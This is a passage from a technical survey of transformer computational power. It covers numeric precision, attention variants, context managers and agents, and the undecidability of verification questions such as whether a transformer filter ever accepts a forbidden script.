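The code in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction fails even sooner. It represents cell i by the vector (i, 1, −i, −1), scaled to length 1. In exact arithmetic, each vector's dot product with itself is 1 and its dot product with any other vector is smaller, but only by about 1/(2i⁴) for a neighbouring cell. After rounding to bfloat16, the vector for cell 7 has a dot product of 0.998 with itself and 1.001 with the vector for cell 6, so the network reads the wrong cell. Brösamle and Eckstein found this failure and calculated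 that the code breaks at cell 61 in the 32-bit format and at cell 7,875 in the 64-bit format.

Real models can tell position 7 from position 6. Most of them encode positions in other ways, and they were not built to simulate Turing machines. The example shows only that a network designed for a proof in exact arithmetic can fail almost immediately when run on ordinary hardware.

### Unbounded, logarithmic and constant precision

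Theoretical papers assume that precision is unbounded, grows with the logarithm of the text's length, or is constant. The difference is large, and the table gives rough figures for a run of a million steps.

| Precision | Bits per number | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | Up to about two million | Networks can simulate any Turing machine by storing its tape inside their numbers |
| Logarithmic | A small multiple of 20 | Transformers with hard attention can simulate any Turing machine through chain of thought |
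| Constant | 16, for example | Without position codes, a transformer recognises only some of the regular languages |

Some transformer proofs need unbounded precision too. Brösamle and Eckstein point to a 2020 proof by Bhattamishra and colleagues in which a transformer simulates Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent network. The transformer therefore needs as many bits of precision as the tape has cells, up to a constant factor.

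Strobl and colleagues report that logarithmic-precision transformers can answer exactly the questions in P if their chain of thought may grow polynomially with the input. Without chain of thought, logarithmic-precision transformers with softmax attention stay within TC⁰, the class of questions that circuits with a fixed number of layers can answer if their gates can take majority votes.

### One transformer at constant precision

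In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) determined exactly which languages a transformer can recognise with constant precision, softmax attention and no position codes, when each position attends only to earlier ones. Such transformers can check any condition built from "this symbol is an a" and "an earlier position meets a condition of this kind", combined with "and" and "not". Finite automata that never return to a state after leaving it recognise the same languages.

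For example, a transformer of this kind can check whether a string contains an a, later a b, and later still a c. An automaton for this task never returns to a state it has left. The transformer cannot recognise the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on at every length, because an automaton for them must keep switching between expecting an a and expecting a b. Li and Cotterell trained transformers on languages of both kinds. The models were perfectly accurate on strings longer than those in training for the languages that the theory predicts they can recognise, and they consistently made mistakes on the others.

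Rounding limits how many positions attention can cover. If attention spreads its weight equally over n tokens, each token gets 1/n, which rounds to zero when n is large enough. In the standard 16-bit format with 11 significant bits, whose smallest positive number is 2^−24, this happens at about 33.6 million tokens.

Chain of thought does not help such a model. If a finite automaton's state determines the next token and decoding is deterministic, the state at the end of the prompt determines everything the model will write. The automaton has finitely many states, so the model can produce only finitely many different continuations across all prompts. It therefore cannot add numbers of every length, because addition has infinitely many answers.

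A position code that marked every prime position, for example, would let a transformer recognise languages that are not regular, even if the code took only one bit. But the codes in use are not like this. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) considers the common rotary encoding, which represents the distance between two tokens by angles. It proves that no single constant-precision transformer with this encoding is Turing-complete, even with unlimited chain of thought. The proof examines what happens when a prompt keeps repeating the same piece of text.

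1. Rounding the angles makes the position codes periodic. After some number C of positions, they repeat.
2. Once the prompt contains enough copies, an additional block of C copies only gives attention more positions that look exactly like many earlier ones.
3. These positions change nothing. Numbers with q decimal places cannot be positive and smaller than 10^−q, and Qiao and colleagues treat anything above 10^q as infinite. If the new positions count at all in the softmax, more than 10^(2q) identical terms make its denominator infinite and every weight zero. If their terms round to zero, they contribute nothing.
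4. The same reasoning applies to each layer in turn. The next token is therefore the same with or without the extra block, and so is the rest of the output.

With q = 2, the smallest positive number is 0.01 and anything above 100 counts as infinite, so the sum of 10,001 identical positive terms counts as infinite. If the prompt is 1+1+…+1, each additional 1 changes the correct answer, but beyond some length, adding C more 1s doesn't change the transformer's answer. The theorem applies to every Turing machine that gives a different answer for each number of copies of some repeatable piece of input.

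Ordinary hardware does not treat large sums as infinite in this way. A running total in bfloat16 that grows by 1 at each step gets stuck at 256, because 257 needs nine significant bits and bfloat16 has eight. But the total can still take only finitely many values, so the conclusion should not depend on this convention. The order of addition does matter, because rounding can make the same numbers add up to a different total in a different order. Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that results of this kind assume a fixed order.

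Even when a transformer can recognize only regular languages, an equivalent automaton may have to be very large. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that some constant-precision transformers of size polynomial in N can count up to about 2^(2^N), so the smallest equivalent automaton is doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. For N = 10, 2^(2^N) has 309 digits.

### Kinds of attention

Suppose four positions have scores 2, 5, 5 and 1. The kinds of attention in the literature divide the weight among them as follows.

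| Attention | Weights | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unique hard, leftmost | 0, 1, 0, 0 | The first of the highest-scoring positions gets everything |
| Unique hard, rightmost | 0, 0, 1, 0 | The last of them gets everything |
| Average hard | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | The highest-scoring positions share equally |
| Softmax | 0.024, 0.483, 0.483, 0.009 | A position with score s gets a share proportional to e^s |

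Softmax attention approaches average hard attention as all the scores are multiplied by a larger and larger constant. At constant precision, how ties are broken matters more than the choice between hard attention and softmax. *Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete et al., 2025) showed that, without position codes, leftmost hard attention can recognise exactly the same languages as softmax. Together with Li and Cotterell's results, this makes softmax, average hard and leftmost hard attention equally powerful. Rightmost hard attention is stronger and can recognise all star-free languages, which are the regular languages that can be described without an operator for unlimited repetition if "not" is allowed.

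Rightmost attention can find the most recent position that meets a condition, which the other kinds cannot do at every input length. Jerad and colleagues suggest this is why transformers do poorly on the flip-flop task, where the model must recall the symbol that followed the latest "write" instruction. Reading a Turing machine's tape from a record of its steps is the same kind of task. Pérez and colleagues could use average hard attention for it only because their precise scores are highest for the most recent visit to a cell.

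### How softmax dilutes attention

Softmax gives every token some weight, so a large number of irrelevant tokens can outweigh the relevant one. Suppose that the target's score is 10 higher than that of each of n other tokens. Its weight is then

e^10 / (e^10 + n), where e^10 ≈ 22,026.

If a target token's attention score exceeds every other token's by exactly 10, softmax gives it 99.5 percent of the weight among 100 other tokens, half among about 22,000, and 2 percent among a million. To keep half the weight, the target's lead has to grow as the natural logarithm of the number of other tokens, reaching 13.8 for a million. A model with fixed weights and bounded internal values has a maximum lead, so a long enough text will always dilute its attention.

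Qiao and colleagues worked out what this does to the network's output. Consider a transformer with L layers reading n tokens, and change one token other than the last. They prove that the output changes by at most

C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where C depends on the transformer but not on the text. In the first layer, a single token can have only about 1/n of the weight. Each further layer can add a factor of ln n, because the changed token has by then slightly altered every later position as well. The bound is tight, since for every depth some transformer reaches it up to a constant factor.

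The bound holds even if the transformer's own calculations are exact. As the input grows, the effect of any single token on the next-token scores approaches zero, so changing one digit of a long sum hardly changes the scores even though it changes the answer. Qiao and colleagues conclude that no fixed transformer of this kind can do arithmetic at every length if its preferred token must always lead the runner-up by some fixed margin.

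A deterministic decoding rule does not need a fixed margin, because it can pick the top token however small its lead. Qiao and colleagues have a weaker result for this case. If training draws the weights from a continuous distribution, and the model may use only a limited number of different chains of thought for each input, then the probability that it does arithmetic correctly at every length is zero. This is not very informative, because any particular setting of the weights has probability zero under a continuous distribution, and 16-bit weights don't follow such a distribution. They acknowledge that it remains open whether some transformer with exact arithmetic and ordinary softmax is Turing-complete without further assumptions.

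These results also concern extreme lengths. For a model with 32 layers, the factor (ln n)^31 / n grows very large and falls back below 1 only at about 10^68 tokens. The bound therefore does not explain why a real model makes mistakes in a text of 100,000 tokens, although dilution can occur at that length.

Dilution also increases the precision a network needs. If a token's effect shrinks roughly as 1/n, the network can detect it only if its numbers have on the order of log n bits.

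### Turing-completeness with softmax

Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that hard attention is not necessary for Turing completeness. They avoid the difficult step of finding one cell among many by simulating a counter machine. This machine has a few counters, each containing a whole number, and its rules add to or subtract from them depending on which are zero. Counter machines can compute everything a Turing machine can.

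Softmax attention is well suited to counting. The transformer writes one token for each step of the counter machine, and a counter's value is the sum of the changes recorded so far. Attention that weights all tokens equally computes this sum divided by the length of the text, and the network only has to check whether the result is zero or positive.

However, counter machines can be extremely slow. To store a stack in a counter, the machine must encode the whole stack as one number, and adding a symbol at least doubles that number. A stack of 20 bits is enough to reach a million, and doubling a million takes about a million steps because a counter changes only by small fixed amounts. Simulating t steps of a Turing machine can therefore require a number of tokens exponential in t. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that the numbers then need on the order of t bits, because a difference of one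 count becomes a tiny fraction of the text. The precision is again proportional to the Turing machine's running time, and the exponential slowdown resembles that of Siegelmann and Sontag's 1991 network.

The proof makes three further assumptions. It multiplies the attention scores by log n, allows units that jump from 0 to 1, and needs relative position encodings for general inputs. Without these encodings, the transformer can count symbols but cannot keep track of their order well enough to recognise palindromes. The multiplier prevents the other tokens from diluting the target's attention weight. With natural logarithms, a score lead of 2 becomes 2 ln n, which gives the target a weight of n²/(n² + n), or 99.9999 percent for a million other tokens. Qiao and colleagues assume bounded scores and no jumps, so their theorems do not contradict this one.

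Jiang and colleagues also showed that an idealised learning procedure would find transformers of this kind, given long enough training examples. In their experiments, trained transformers generalised to longer inputs on tasks such as recognising prime numbers.

### Low precision in a larger network

Brösamle and Eckstein combine softmax with low precision by making the network larger. Instead of putting the whole position into one number, as the code 1/i does, they use one number for each binary digit of the position, either 1 or −1. Positions 190 and 191, whose codes collide above, become 10111110 and 10111111 (with 0 standing for −1), which clearly differ in the last digit. For 16-digit codes, the product of a code with itself is 16, and its product with any other code is at most 14. This gap does not shrink as positions get larger.

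A constant gap makes it much easier to replace hard attention with softmax. If the highest score leads by β and there are n positions, the hard and softmax attention weights differ by at most 2n·e^(−β) in total. For 65,536 tokens and a typical attention head size, multiplying the queries and keys each by 13.3 raises the smallest possible lead from 0.09 to about 15.6, which reduces this bound to about 0.02. The values inside the network are meant to be −1, 0 or 1, so a small additional layer can correct errors of up to 1/4. This correction would not work for codes like 1/i, because the layer would have to grow with the number of possible codes.

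Longer texts require more layers. For texts of up to 2^r tokens, the hard-attention version needs 8 + 5r/2 layers, because it finds the latest visit to a cell by a binary search that examines one digit at a time. The version with softmax and rounding needs twice as many, so doubling the maximum text length adds only five layers to it.

Brösamle and Eckstein applied these formulas to a network the size of GPT-3, which has 96 layers. It could handle 65,536 tokens, enough to simulate about 8,000 steps of a Turing machine. A machine with three tapes, ten symbols and 49 states would barely fit. The bfloat16 format allows far more tokens. With n tokens, attention weights as small as 1/n have to stay within the format's normal range, which goes down to 2^−126, so bfloat16 suffices for up to 2^126, or about 10^38, tokens. By the formula above, a network that handles that many tokens would need 646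 layers.

The Sudoku experiment described earlier gives this account some support, since extra layers helped and extra bits did not. Training the six-layer model on 50 billion tokens instead of 20 billion also helped, but mainly on shorter puzzles. The experiment covers one task and a handful of training runs, and Brösamle and Eckstein caution that they would need longer runs with other settings to establish that six layers are too few.

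### Which assumption carries more of the result

The results for networks of fixed size can be arranged by precision and attention. The entries for constant precision assume no position codes.

| | Constant precision | Growing precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention | At most the star-free languages | Turing-complete, as Pérez and colleagues proved |
| Softmax attention | A smaller class, the same as for leftmost hard attention | Turing-complete with scores scaled by log n, as Jiang and colleagues proved |

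The result depends more on precision than on hard attention. With constant precision, a transformer can recognize only regular languages, even with the strongest kind of hard attention. If precision grows, softmax can replace hard attention, but only with the scaled scores, and the simulation is much slower. Hard attention mainly makes the simulation efficient, since Pérez and colleagues need only one token per step.

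Growing precision can be replaced, but only by something else that grows. Brösamle and Eckstein let depth and width grow instead. Li and Wang keep the number of bits constant across their scaling family, but use position codes that depend on how much tape the machine uses. Each construction has to tell more and more positions apart, which a transformer with fixed weights, number format and position codes cannot do.

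If bfloat16 can support a simulation over 10^38 tokens, a model built to simulate a Turing machine would run out of layers and context window long before its number format limited it. The use of 16-bit arithmetic therefore does not imply that deployed models are computationally weak.

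## Unbounded context and the software around the model

A language model that keeps writing will eventually fill its context window, no matter how precise its arithmetic is. The context manager, the software that chooses which tokens the model reads, must then drop some of the text or store it elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that existing work on Turing-completeness is limited by the fact that real models have bounded windows. Cui and colleagues start from a bounded window and ask what a fixed system can compute with different context managers.

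In their model, the context manager holds a string that can be longer than the window and updates it after each new token. A manager that could run arbitrary programs would make the question trivial, so they analyse only simple ones. A simple manager can keep text in a queue, taking tokens off the front and adding them at the end, but it has only a fixed amount of memory for anything else.

### Summarising old text

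Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex CLI have a command that replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary. In the version that Cui and colleagues analyse, the context manager waits until the context window is almost full and then prompts the model for a summary. The summary replaces the text the model has just read, which frees space for more of the input.

They prove that such a system has constant memory, meaning that the amount it needs depends on the window and not on the length of the input. The proof simulates the system on a Turing machine that reads the input once, from left to right. The machine copies tokens onto a work tape until they fill the window, computes the summary, erases everything else and reads on. Its work tape never holds more than one window of text and the scratch work for one pass through the network. Machines with constant memory recognise only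 regular languages, so this system also recognises only regular languages.

The system cannot check whether two strings of 0s and 1s, separated by a # sign, are equal if the strings can be arbitrarily long. Suppose the window holds 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. It has at most about 10^500,000 possible contents, or roughly 2^1,661,000. There are 2^1,700,000 strings of 1.7 million bits, so at least two of these strings, u and v, must leave the system in exactly the same state when it reaches the # sign, even if the manager has thousands of bits of its own. The system therefore gives the same answer for u#u and v#u, although only the first pair is equal.

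Better summaries would not solve this, because the argument applies to any summary that fits in the window. Rereading the input would not help either, since a machine with constant memory recognises only regular languages even if it can move back and forth over its input. Software that keeps only the latest tokens also has constant memory.

Constant memory can still be enough for very long computations, as the Sudoku models that continued from their own summaries showed.

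### A queue that keeps its length

The second manager that Cui and colleagues analyse keeps the whole text in a queue, and the window covers the first N tokens. The manager adds the model's output to the end of the queue, removes the first token, and moves the window along by one. They call this a sliding window, but a sliding window usually covers the latest tokens. Here, the model's output enters the window only after the window has moved far enough along the queue to reach it.

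Each step removes one token and adds one, so the queue stays as long as the input. A Turing machine whose tape length is proportional to the input length can therefore simulate the system. Cui and colleagues also prove the converse, that every Turing machine that needs only this much tape can be simulated by some system of this kind, even one with a window of two tokens.

This is enough memory to compare two strings of any length. A machine can cross off the first remaining symbol on each side of the #, check that the two match, and repeat. For example, 011#011 becomes X11#X11, then XX1#XX1, then XXX#XXX. If it finds a mismatch or one side runs out first, the strings differ. The crossed-off symbols record its progress, so the procedure needs no space beyond the text.

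The proof of the converse has two parts. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) showed that a fixed table of rules, each giving the output for one pair of tokens, can simulate the Turing machine. Cui and colleagues then showed that a one-layer transformer can implement any such table with ordinary softmax and constant precision. If the two tokens differ, one attention head blends them with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and another head uses the reverse weights. The feed-forward network recovers both tokens from the two blends and looks up the output for that pair.

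The hard part is moving around the text, because the model sees only the two tokens at the front. In the following queue of four tokens, brackets mark the simulated machine's position:

1. 1 2 (3) 4
2. 2 (3) 4 1
3. (3) 4 1 (2)
4. 4 1 (2) 3

When the model reads 2 followed by a marked 3, it writes a marked 2. When it then reads the marked 3 at the front, it writes 3 without the mark. After three steps, the mark has moved one place to the left.

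The model cannot move the mark to the right directly, because a token's left-hand neighbour is already outside the window by the time the token reaches the front. But the queue of n tokens is circular, so n − 1 moves to the left bring the mark to the neighbour on the right. The system must keep track of its starting point to stop at the right place. Schuurmans and colleagues solve this with additional marks, a fast one that circles the queue and a slow one that advances one place per circuit. A single move to the right takes n(n − 1)² + n + 1 steps, which is nearly a billion for a queue of 1,000 tokens.

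### Two tokens per step

A queue of constant length cannot simulate a machine that needs more and more tape. Schuurmans and colleagues therefore put an end marker in the text. When the simulated machine reaches it, the model writes two tokens, a blank cell and a new end marker, so the queue grows by one. With this change, a system with fixed weights and a window of two tokens can simulate any Turing machine.

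Cui and colleagues point out that ordinary decoding, with one token per call, would also work. The manager can call the model twice on the same two tokens, with a different control token in front each time, before moving the window. This requires a window of three tokens.

Schuurmans and colleagues applied their method to a small universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, which translates into 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. They wrote a single system prompt that led Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply every rule correctly when it always chose the most probable token. They conclude that an "unaided" language model can be a general-purpose computer.

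The model is unaided only in the sense that it applies all the rules itself. Almost all of the memory is outside its window, in software that stores a text of unlimited length and feeds it to the model in an unusual order. Schuurmans and colleagues concede that this form of decoding may seem peculiar, since the model learned to predict the token right after the window rather than one at the end of a much longer text.

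### A window as large as the tape

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) avoids external storage by using the context window as the queue. Each token records a symbol and a state of the simulated machine. The oldest token contains the symbol to be read next, and the newest contains the current state. A position code of 2 for the oldest token, 1 for the newest and 0 for the rest makes hard attention select the oldest. The feed-forward network looks up the rule for that symbol and state, the transformer writes a new token, and the oldest token leaves the window. The construction needs only one layer with one attention head.

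Simulating a machine with a longer tape requires changing only the window length and the position code, which must locate the oldest token in the window. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate such a transformer by storing the window's tokens on its tape. Li and Wang conclude that constant-size transformers with a window proportional to s(n) can answer exactly the same yes-or-no questions as Turing machines with a tape proportional to s(n), for any s(n) at least as large as the input length.

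In the construction by Pérez and colleagues, the context window must cover every step of the run. For a computation that takes a million steps on 1,000 cells of tape, the window must hold more than a million tokens. Li and Wang's construction needs a window of only about 1,000 tokens for the same computation, but its chain of thought can grow to around a billion tokens, because the model may have to cycle through the whole queue for each step of the machine.

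In *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, Li and Wang remove most of this overhead by distributing the tape over many queues of increasing length. The cells near the machine's current position are in the shortest queues, which cycle quickly, and the machine rarely needs the longer ones. If the transformer's number of layers times its number of attention heads per layer is 6,000, simulating each step of a two-tape machine takes a number of tokens proportional to s(n)^0.002, which hardly grows. Each token has to attend only to tokens at fixed distances, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 positions back.

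These results also indicate that a deployed model has little memory without outside storage. A million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 hold about 16.6 million bits, or two megabytes.

### External memory

In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) gave the language model Flan-U-PaLM 540B a memory outside its context window. The memory was a dictionary, a data structure that stores values under names. The software repeatedly fetches the next prompt from the dictionary, fills in the symbol from the current tape cell, calls the model, and stores the values that the model's answer assigns.

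Schuurmans used this system to simulate the same 15-state universal machine. Each state has a prompt that gives the result for reading a 0 and, usually, a condition that changes the result if the symbol is 1. One state does the same thing for both symbols, so there are only 29 different cases. The model gave the right answer in all of them. It always chose the most probable token, and the prompts do not get longer as the tape grows, so these 29 checks cover runs of any length.

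Even so, the behaviour was brittle. Some other models failed, and Schuurmans had to use "if, then" conditions because the answers to "if, then, else" conditions were unreliable. Schuurmans states that universality requires an unbounded external memory.

The table summarises what a fixed transformer can do with each kind of software.

| What the software does | Memory | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
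| Keeps only the latest tokens | Constant | At most the regular languages |
| Summarises old text | Constant | At most the regular languages |
| Keeps a queue and adds one token per step | Proportional to the input | Turing machines with a tape proportional to the input |
| Keeps a queue and sometimes adds two tokens | Grows as needed | All Turing machines |
| Reads and writes an external store | Grows as needed | All Turing machines |

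### Agents

An agent is a system in which software calls a language model repeatedly, gives it access to tools and stores results between calls. Qiao and colleagues proved that a single transformer with constant precision is not Turing-complete, but that agents built from such transformers are. For every Turing machine, they construct an agent that gives the same output on every input where the machine halts.

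The agent's memory contains the machine's tape, with the current state written next to the cell that the machine is reading. Each cycle simulates one step:

1. A decision model reads the memory and checks whether the machine has halted.
2. A search tool finds the state and copies it along with the symbols on either side.
3. An execution model applies the machine's rule and rewrites this short passage.
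4. A replacement tool puts the passage back and adds a blank cell at each end of the tape.

The machine from earlier replaces `ab` with `cb`. Before its fourth step on the input `aab`, the memory contains `a [fix] a b`. The search tool copies `a [fix] a`, the execution model returns `a c [seek]`, and the memory becomes `a c [seek] b`.

The tools are the same for every Turing machine, and one transformer can fill both roles if a special token indicates which one. For a machine with 16 states, the passage that the search tool copies has only eight tokens, four of which encode the state. However, the decision model reads the entire memory, which grows as the machine runs, so the theorem as stated still requires an unlimited context window. This looks easy to fix, because the copied passage includes the state, and a model with a short window could check there whether the machine has halted.

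Qiao and colleagues also compared agents with single models on 1,300 arithmetic problems that had between 1 and 30 operations. The single model had to solve each problem in one response. In the agent, the model chose an operation, a tool fetched the two numbers, the model calculated the result in a separate call, and another tool wrote it back. For problems with 30 operations, the agent's accuracy was higher by 23 percentage points with Llama 3.1 8B, 18 with Qwen3 8B and 35 with GLM-4.5-Air. On short problems, the agent was sometimes no better or worse, because each extra call is another chance to make a mistake.

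They broke down the errors for GLM-4.5-Air over all 1,300 problems.

| | Single model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.92% | 83.38% |
| Mathematical errors | 341 | 126 |
| Truncated or badly formatted answers | 11 | 90 |

The agent could write up to 30,720 tokens on the longest problems, with two calls per operation and 512 tokens per call, while the single model could write at most 1,024. Truncation explains few of the single model's errors, at least for GLM-4.5-Air, so the step-by-step procedure probably did help. But problems with 30 operations fit easily into any modern context window. The experiment shows that agents can be more reliable on moderately long tasks, but it does not show that they have unbounded memory.

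The theorem also assumes that the models never make a mistake. If an agent had an independent 99.9 percent chance of getting each step right, it would complete 1,000 steps without an error only 37 percent of the time. Schuurmans avoided this problem with deterministic decoding and a small set of prompts that could all be tested. Most agents receive too many different prompts to test them all.

### How much the model contributes

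A context manager that can run arbitrary programs is Turing-complete even without the transformer. The Turing-completeness of agents with a code interpreter, which are now common, therefore comes from the interpreter and its storage.

The other constructions leave the model only a little more to do. In Schuurmans's system, the model stands in for a table with 30 entries. Each entry specifies a symbol, a direction and a next state, which takes six bits, so the whole table fits into 180 bits. The software could probably have handled this lookup too. It already replaces variable names with their values, and with one more level of replacement it could look up the right entry in the dictionary. The model would then only need to repeat its prompt.

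The same is true of any computer. A processor without memory is also a finite automaton, and Turing's own machine consists of a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. Processors are still important even though the memory is elsewhere. An agent with unlimited storage can accurately be called Turing-complete if the term refers to the whole system. The language model alone does not have this power, and a better model would not have more of it.

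The model also matters because, in a real agent, it decides which programs to write and when to run them, so two agents with the same interpreter can behave completely differently. Turing-completeness does not capture this difference, because it concerns only which functions a system could compute if someone set it up to do so.

### Disks that can grow and runs without an end

All of the Turing-complete systems above need storage that never runs out. Real agents have finite disk space, but their operators can usually add more.

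A Turing machine never uses infinitely many cells at once. Schuurmans and colleagues describe a standard way to simulate a Turing machine with a finite list, which gets another cell whenever the machine reaches the end. The list is always finite, but the simulation is correct for every input and any number of steps. Storage, such as a disk, is therefore equivalent to an infinite tape only if someone always extends it before it fills up. Otherwise, a program that needs more space will fail.

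Every actual agent has finite storage in the end, because no operator can keep adding disks forever. But someone can ask whether an agent will ever delete a certain file with the disk it has now, or whether it would ever do so if its operator could add storage without limit. The first question concerns a finite machine, provided everything else about the agent and its surroundings is also finite. The second concerns an idealised machine with unlimited memory, and questions of this kind can form an undecidable class. The second question can be sensible if the operator intends to add storage whenever the agent needs it.

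An agent with fixed storage is still a finite machine, even if it runs with no set end and keeps receiving new input. A time limit also limits how much memory an agent can use, because the agent can write only a limited amount in each step.

How soon an agent fills its disk depends on what it does. An agent that writes 100 tokens per second, at about four bytes each, would take roughly 80 years to fill a one-terabyte disk with its own notes. A program it starts could fill the same disk in about half an hour by writing 500 megabytes per second.

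## Which questions about transformers are undecidable

Several papers prove that some questions about a transformer's overall behaviour are undecidable if its input can be arbitrarily long. This holds even for a transformer without unlimited storage that reads its input once, answers yes or no, and stops. Such a model always halts, but as Rice showed, that alone does not make questions about its overall behaviour decidable.

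### Turning a safety requirement into an emptiness problem

A transformer of this kind accepts a text if it outputs yes and rejects it otherwise. The emptiness problem is to decide whether a given transformer accepts no text. Its complement, satisfiability, is to decide whether the transformer accepts at least one.

Suppose a company uses a transformer to screen scripts before an agent runs them. The filter must never accept a script that contains `delete` without `backup` directly before it. An engineer can turn this requirement into an emptiness problem in three steps.

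1. Build a small transformer that accepts exactly the scripts that break the rule. One attention head looks at the token before each `delete`, and a later layer checks whether any of these tokens is something other than `backup`.
2. Combine it with the filter in a larger transformer that accepts a script only if both parts accept it.
3. Ask whether the larger transformer accepts anything. Any script it accepts is a counterexample to the requirement. If it accepts nothing, the filter meets the requirement.

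*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) motivates this problem with a similar rule, that a certain key must always be followed by a permitted value. The problem also covers a language model's next token. If the model "accepts" a prompt when a certain forbidden token is the most probable next token, emptiness means that no prompt makes the model write that token next.

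The emptiness problem can also be translated into a verification problem, because "this filter never accepts anything" is a requirement. A tool that could verify every requirement would therefore solve the emptiness problem. So would a tool that could decide whether any two transformers accept the same texts, since it could compare the filter with a transformer that accepts nothing. Bollig draws the same conclusion for recurrent networks with exact arithmetic. Their emptiness problem is undecidable, so most other non-trivial verification tasks for them are too.

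As with halting, a search can confirm only one of the two answers. A program that tries all texts in order of length will eventually find an accepted text if one exists, but otherwise it will never stop. It can certify that a model is safe only if it is given a length at which it can stop.

### Tilings written as text

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that emptiness is undecidable for transformers with average hard attention, exact arithmetic, and a position code that gives position i both the number i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i. They tried to make this class as weak as possible. They excluded models that write a chain of thought because the proof by Pérez and colleagues already implies that almost all such questions are undecidable for those models.

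The proof starts from a tiling problem. An instance consists of a finite set of tile types, rules for which types may lie side by side or one above the other, a first tile and a last tile. The tiles form a staircase, with one tile in row 0, two in row 1 and so on. The problem is to decide whether some staircase, of any size, starts with the first tile, ends with the last and obeys the rules. This is undecidable because each row can record a Turing machine's state and tape at one step, with rules that force each row to follow from the previous one. A complete staircase then exists only if the machine halts.

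The transformer's input is a staircase written out row by row.

| Row | Positions in the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 6, 7, 8, 9 |

Row r starts at position 0 + 1 + … + r, and the position code supplies these sums. The largest sum that does not exceed 7 is 6, where row 3 starts, so position 7 is in row 3 and column 1, counting columns from 0. The tile in the same column of the next row is r + 1 positions later. For example, position 4 is in row 2 and column 1, so the tile in column 1 of row 3 is at position 4 + 3 = 7.

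The transformer needs four layers:

1. The first two layers work out the row and column of every tile.
2. In the third layer, three attention heads look at the previous tile, the next tile and the tile in the same column of the next row. A feed-forward network compares them with the rules.
3. In the fourth layer, the last position collects the results. The transformer accepts if it has found no violation.

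For every tiling problem, this gives a transformer that accepts exactly the correct staircases. An algorithm for emptiness would therefore solve every tiling problem, which no algorithm can do. The transformer only checks a finished record of a Turing machine's run, and a longer run only makes the text longer.

Emptiness is still undecidable when the precision grows only logarithmically with the text's length. The largest numbers in the construction are roughly the square of the text's length. For a million tokens, the sum 0 + 1 + … + i reaches about 5 × 10^11, which fits into 39 bits. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that all the other numbers stay similarly small. They left open whether emptiness is also undecidable at this precision with softmax attention.

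### A polynomial equation as a counting task

In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) showed that the question is undecidable even for a much simpler design, with two attention layers and no position codes or masking (the rule that each position may attend only to earlier ones). Such a transformer can count tokens but cannot detect their order, and counting is enough to express polynomial equations.

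Take the equation x² = 2y² + 1, where y must be at least 1. A text made of the tokens x and y represents a possible solution, where x is the number of x tokens and y is the number of y tokens. The transformer should accept a text exactly when these numbers solve the equation. The smallest solution is x = 3 and y = 2, so xxxyy and xyxyx are among the shortest accepted texts.

The software adds an end marker to the text, for a total of six tokens. All attention scores are equal, so attention takes a plain average over all tokens. This averaging can also perform multiplication.

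1. In the first layer, each x token contributes 1 and every other token contributes 0. The average is 3/6. The same method gives 2/6 for y and 1/6 for the end marker.
2. A feed-forward network then gives each x token the value 3/6 and every other token the value 0. It computes max(0, u − (1 − v)), where u is 3/6 and v is 1 for an x token and 0 otherwise.
3. The second layer averages these values. Three of the six tokens have the value 3/6, so the result is 9/36, which is x² divided by the square of the text's length. In the same way, y gives 4/36 and the end marker gives 1/36.
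4. The network computes 9/36 − 2 · 4/36 − 1/36 = 0, so the equation holds.

With the end marker, xxyy has five tokens, and the result is 4/25 − 8/25 − 1/25 = −5/25, so the transformer rejects the text. To recognise zero, the network checks that the result is smaller in absolute value than the end marker's value. Any nonzero result is at least that large because the numerators are whole numbers.

A small change to the equation can make the shortest accepted text enormous. If 61 replaces 2, the smallest solution with y at least 1 is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. The transformer is almost the same, but the shortest text it accepts has nearly two billion tokens, so testing it on every text of up to a billion tokens would not find one that it accepts.

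Mathematicians know how to solve equations of this particular form, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. David Hilbert asked for such an algorithm in 1900, as the tenth in a list of problems, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that none exists. Every such equation translates into a transformer that accepts some text exactly when the equation has a solution, so emptiness is undecidable for these transformers.

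Each averaging step allows one more multiplication, but Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues express terms such as x³ without a third layer by adding new kinds of tokens. For example, x³ = y + 5 becomes the pair u = x² and u · x = y + 5, where u is the number of tokens of a new kind. With a single layer of hard attention, the transformer can express only linear conditions, such as "more x tokens than y tokens", and emptiness is decidable. For a single softmax layer, the problem is open.

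The construction covers softmax because softmax and average hard attention assign exactly the same weights when all scores are equal. It also works at logarithmic precision, but not with a constant number of bits. In the example with two billion tokens, the network has to distinguish zero from one divided by the square of the text's length, which is about 2.5 × 10^−19. With plain fixed-point numbers, this takes about 62 bits after the point, and longer texts need more.

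Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues also trained small softmax transformers to check whether the number of b tokens is at most the k-th power of the number of a tokens, for k from 1 to 5. The models were about 99 percent accurate on texts of up to 500 tokens, the lengths they were trained on, and at least 94 percent accurate on texts of 501 to 1,000 tokens. So transformers can learn to approximate nonlinear counting, but the undecidability proof requires a network that is exactly right at every length.

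### The precision of attention

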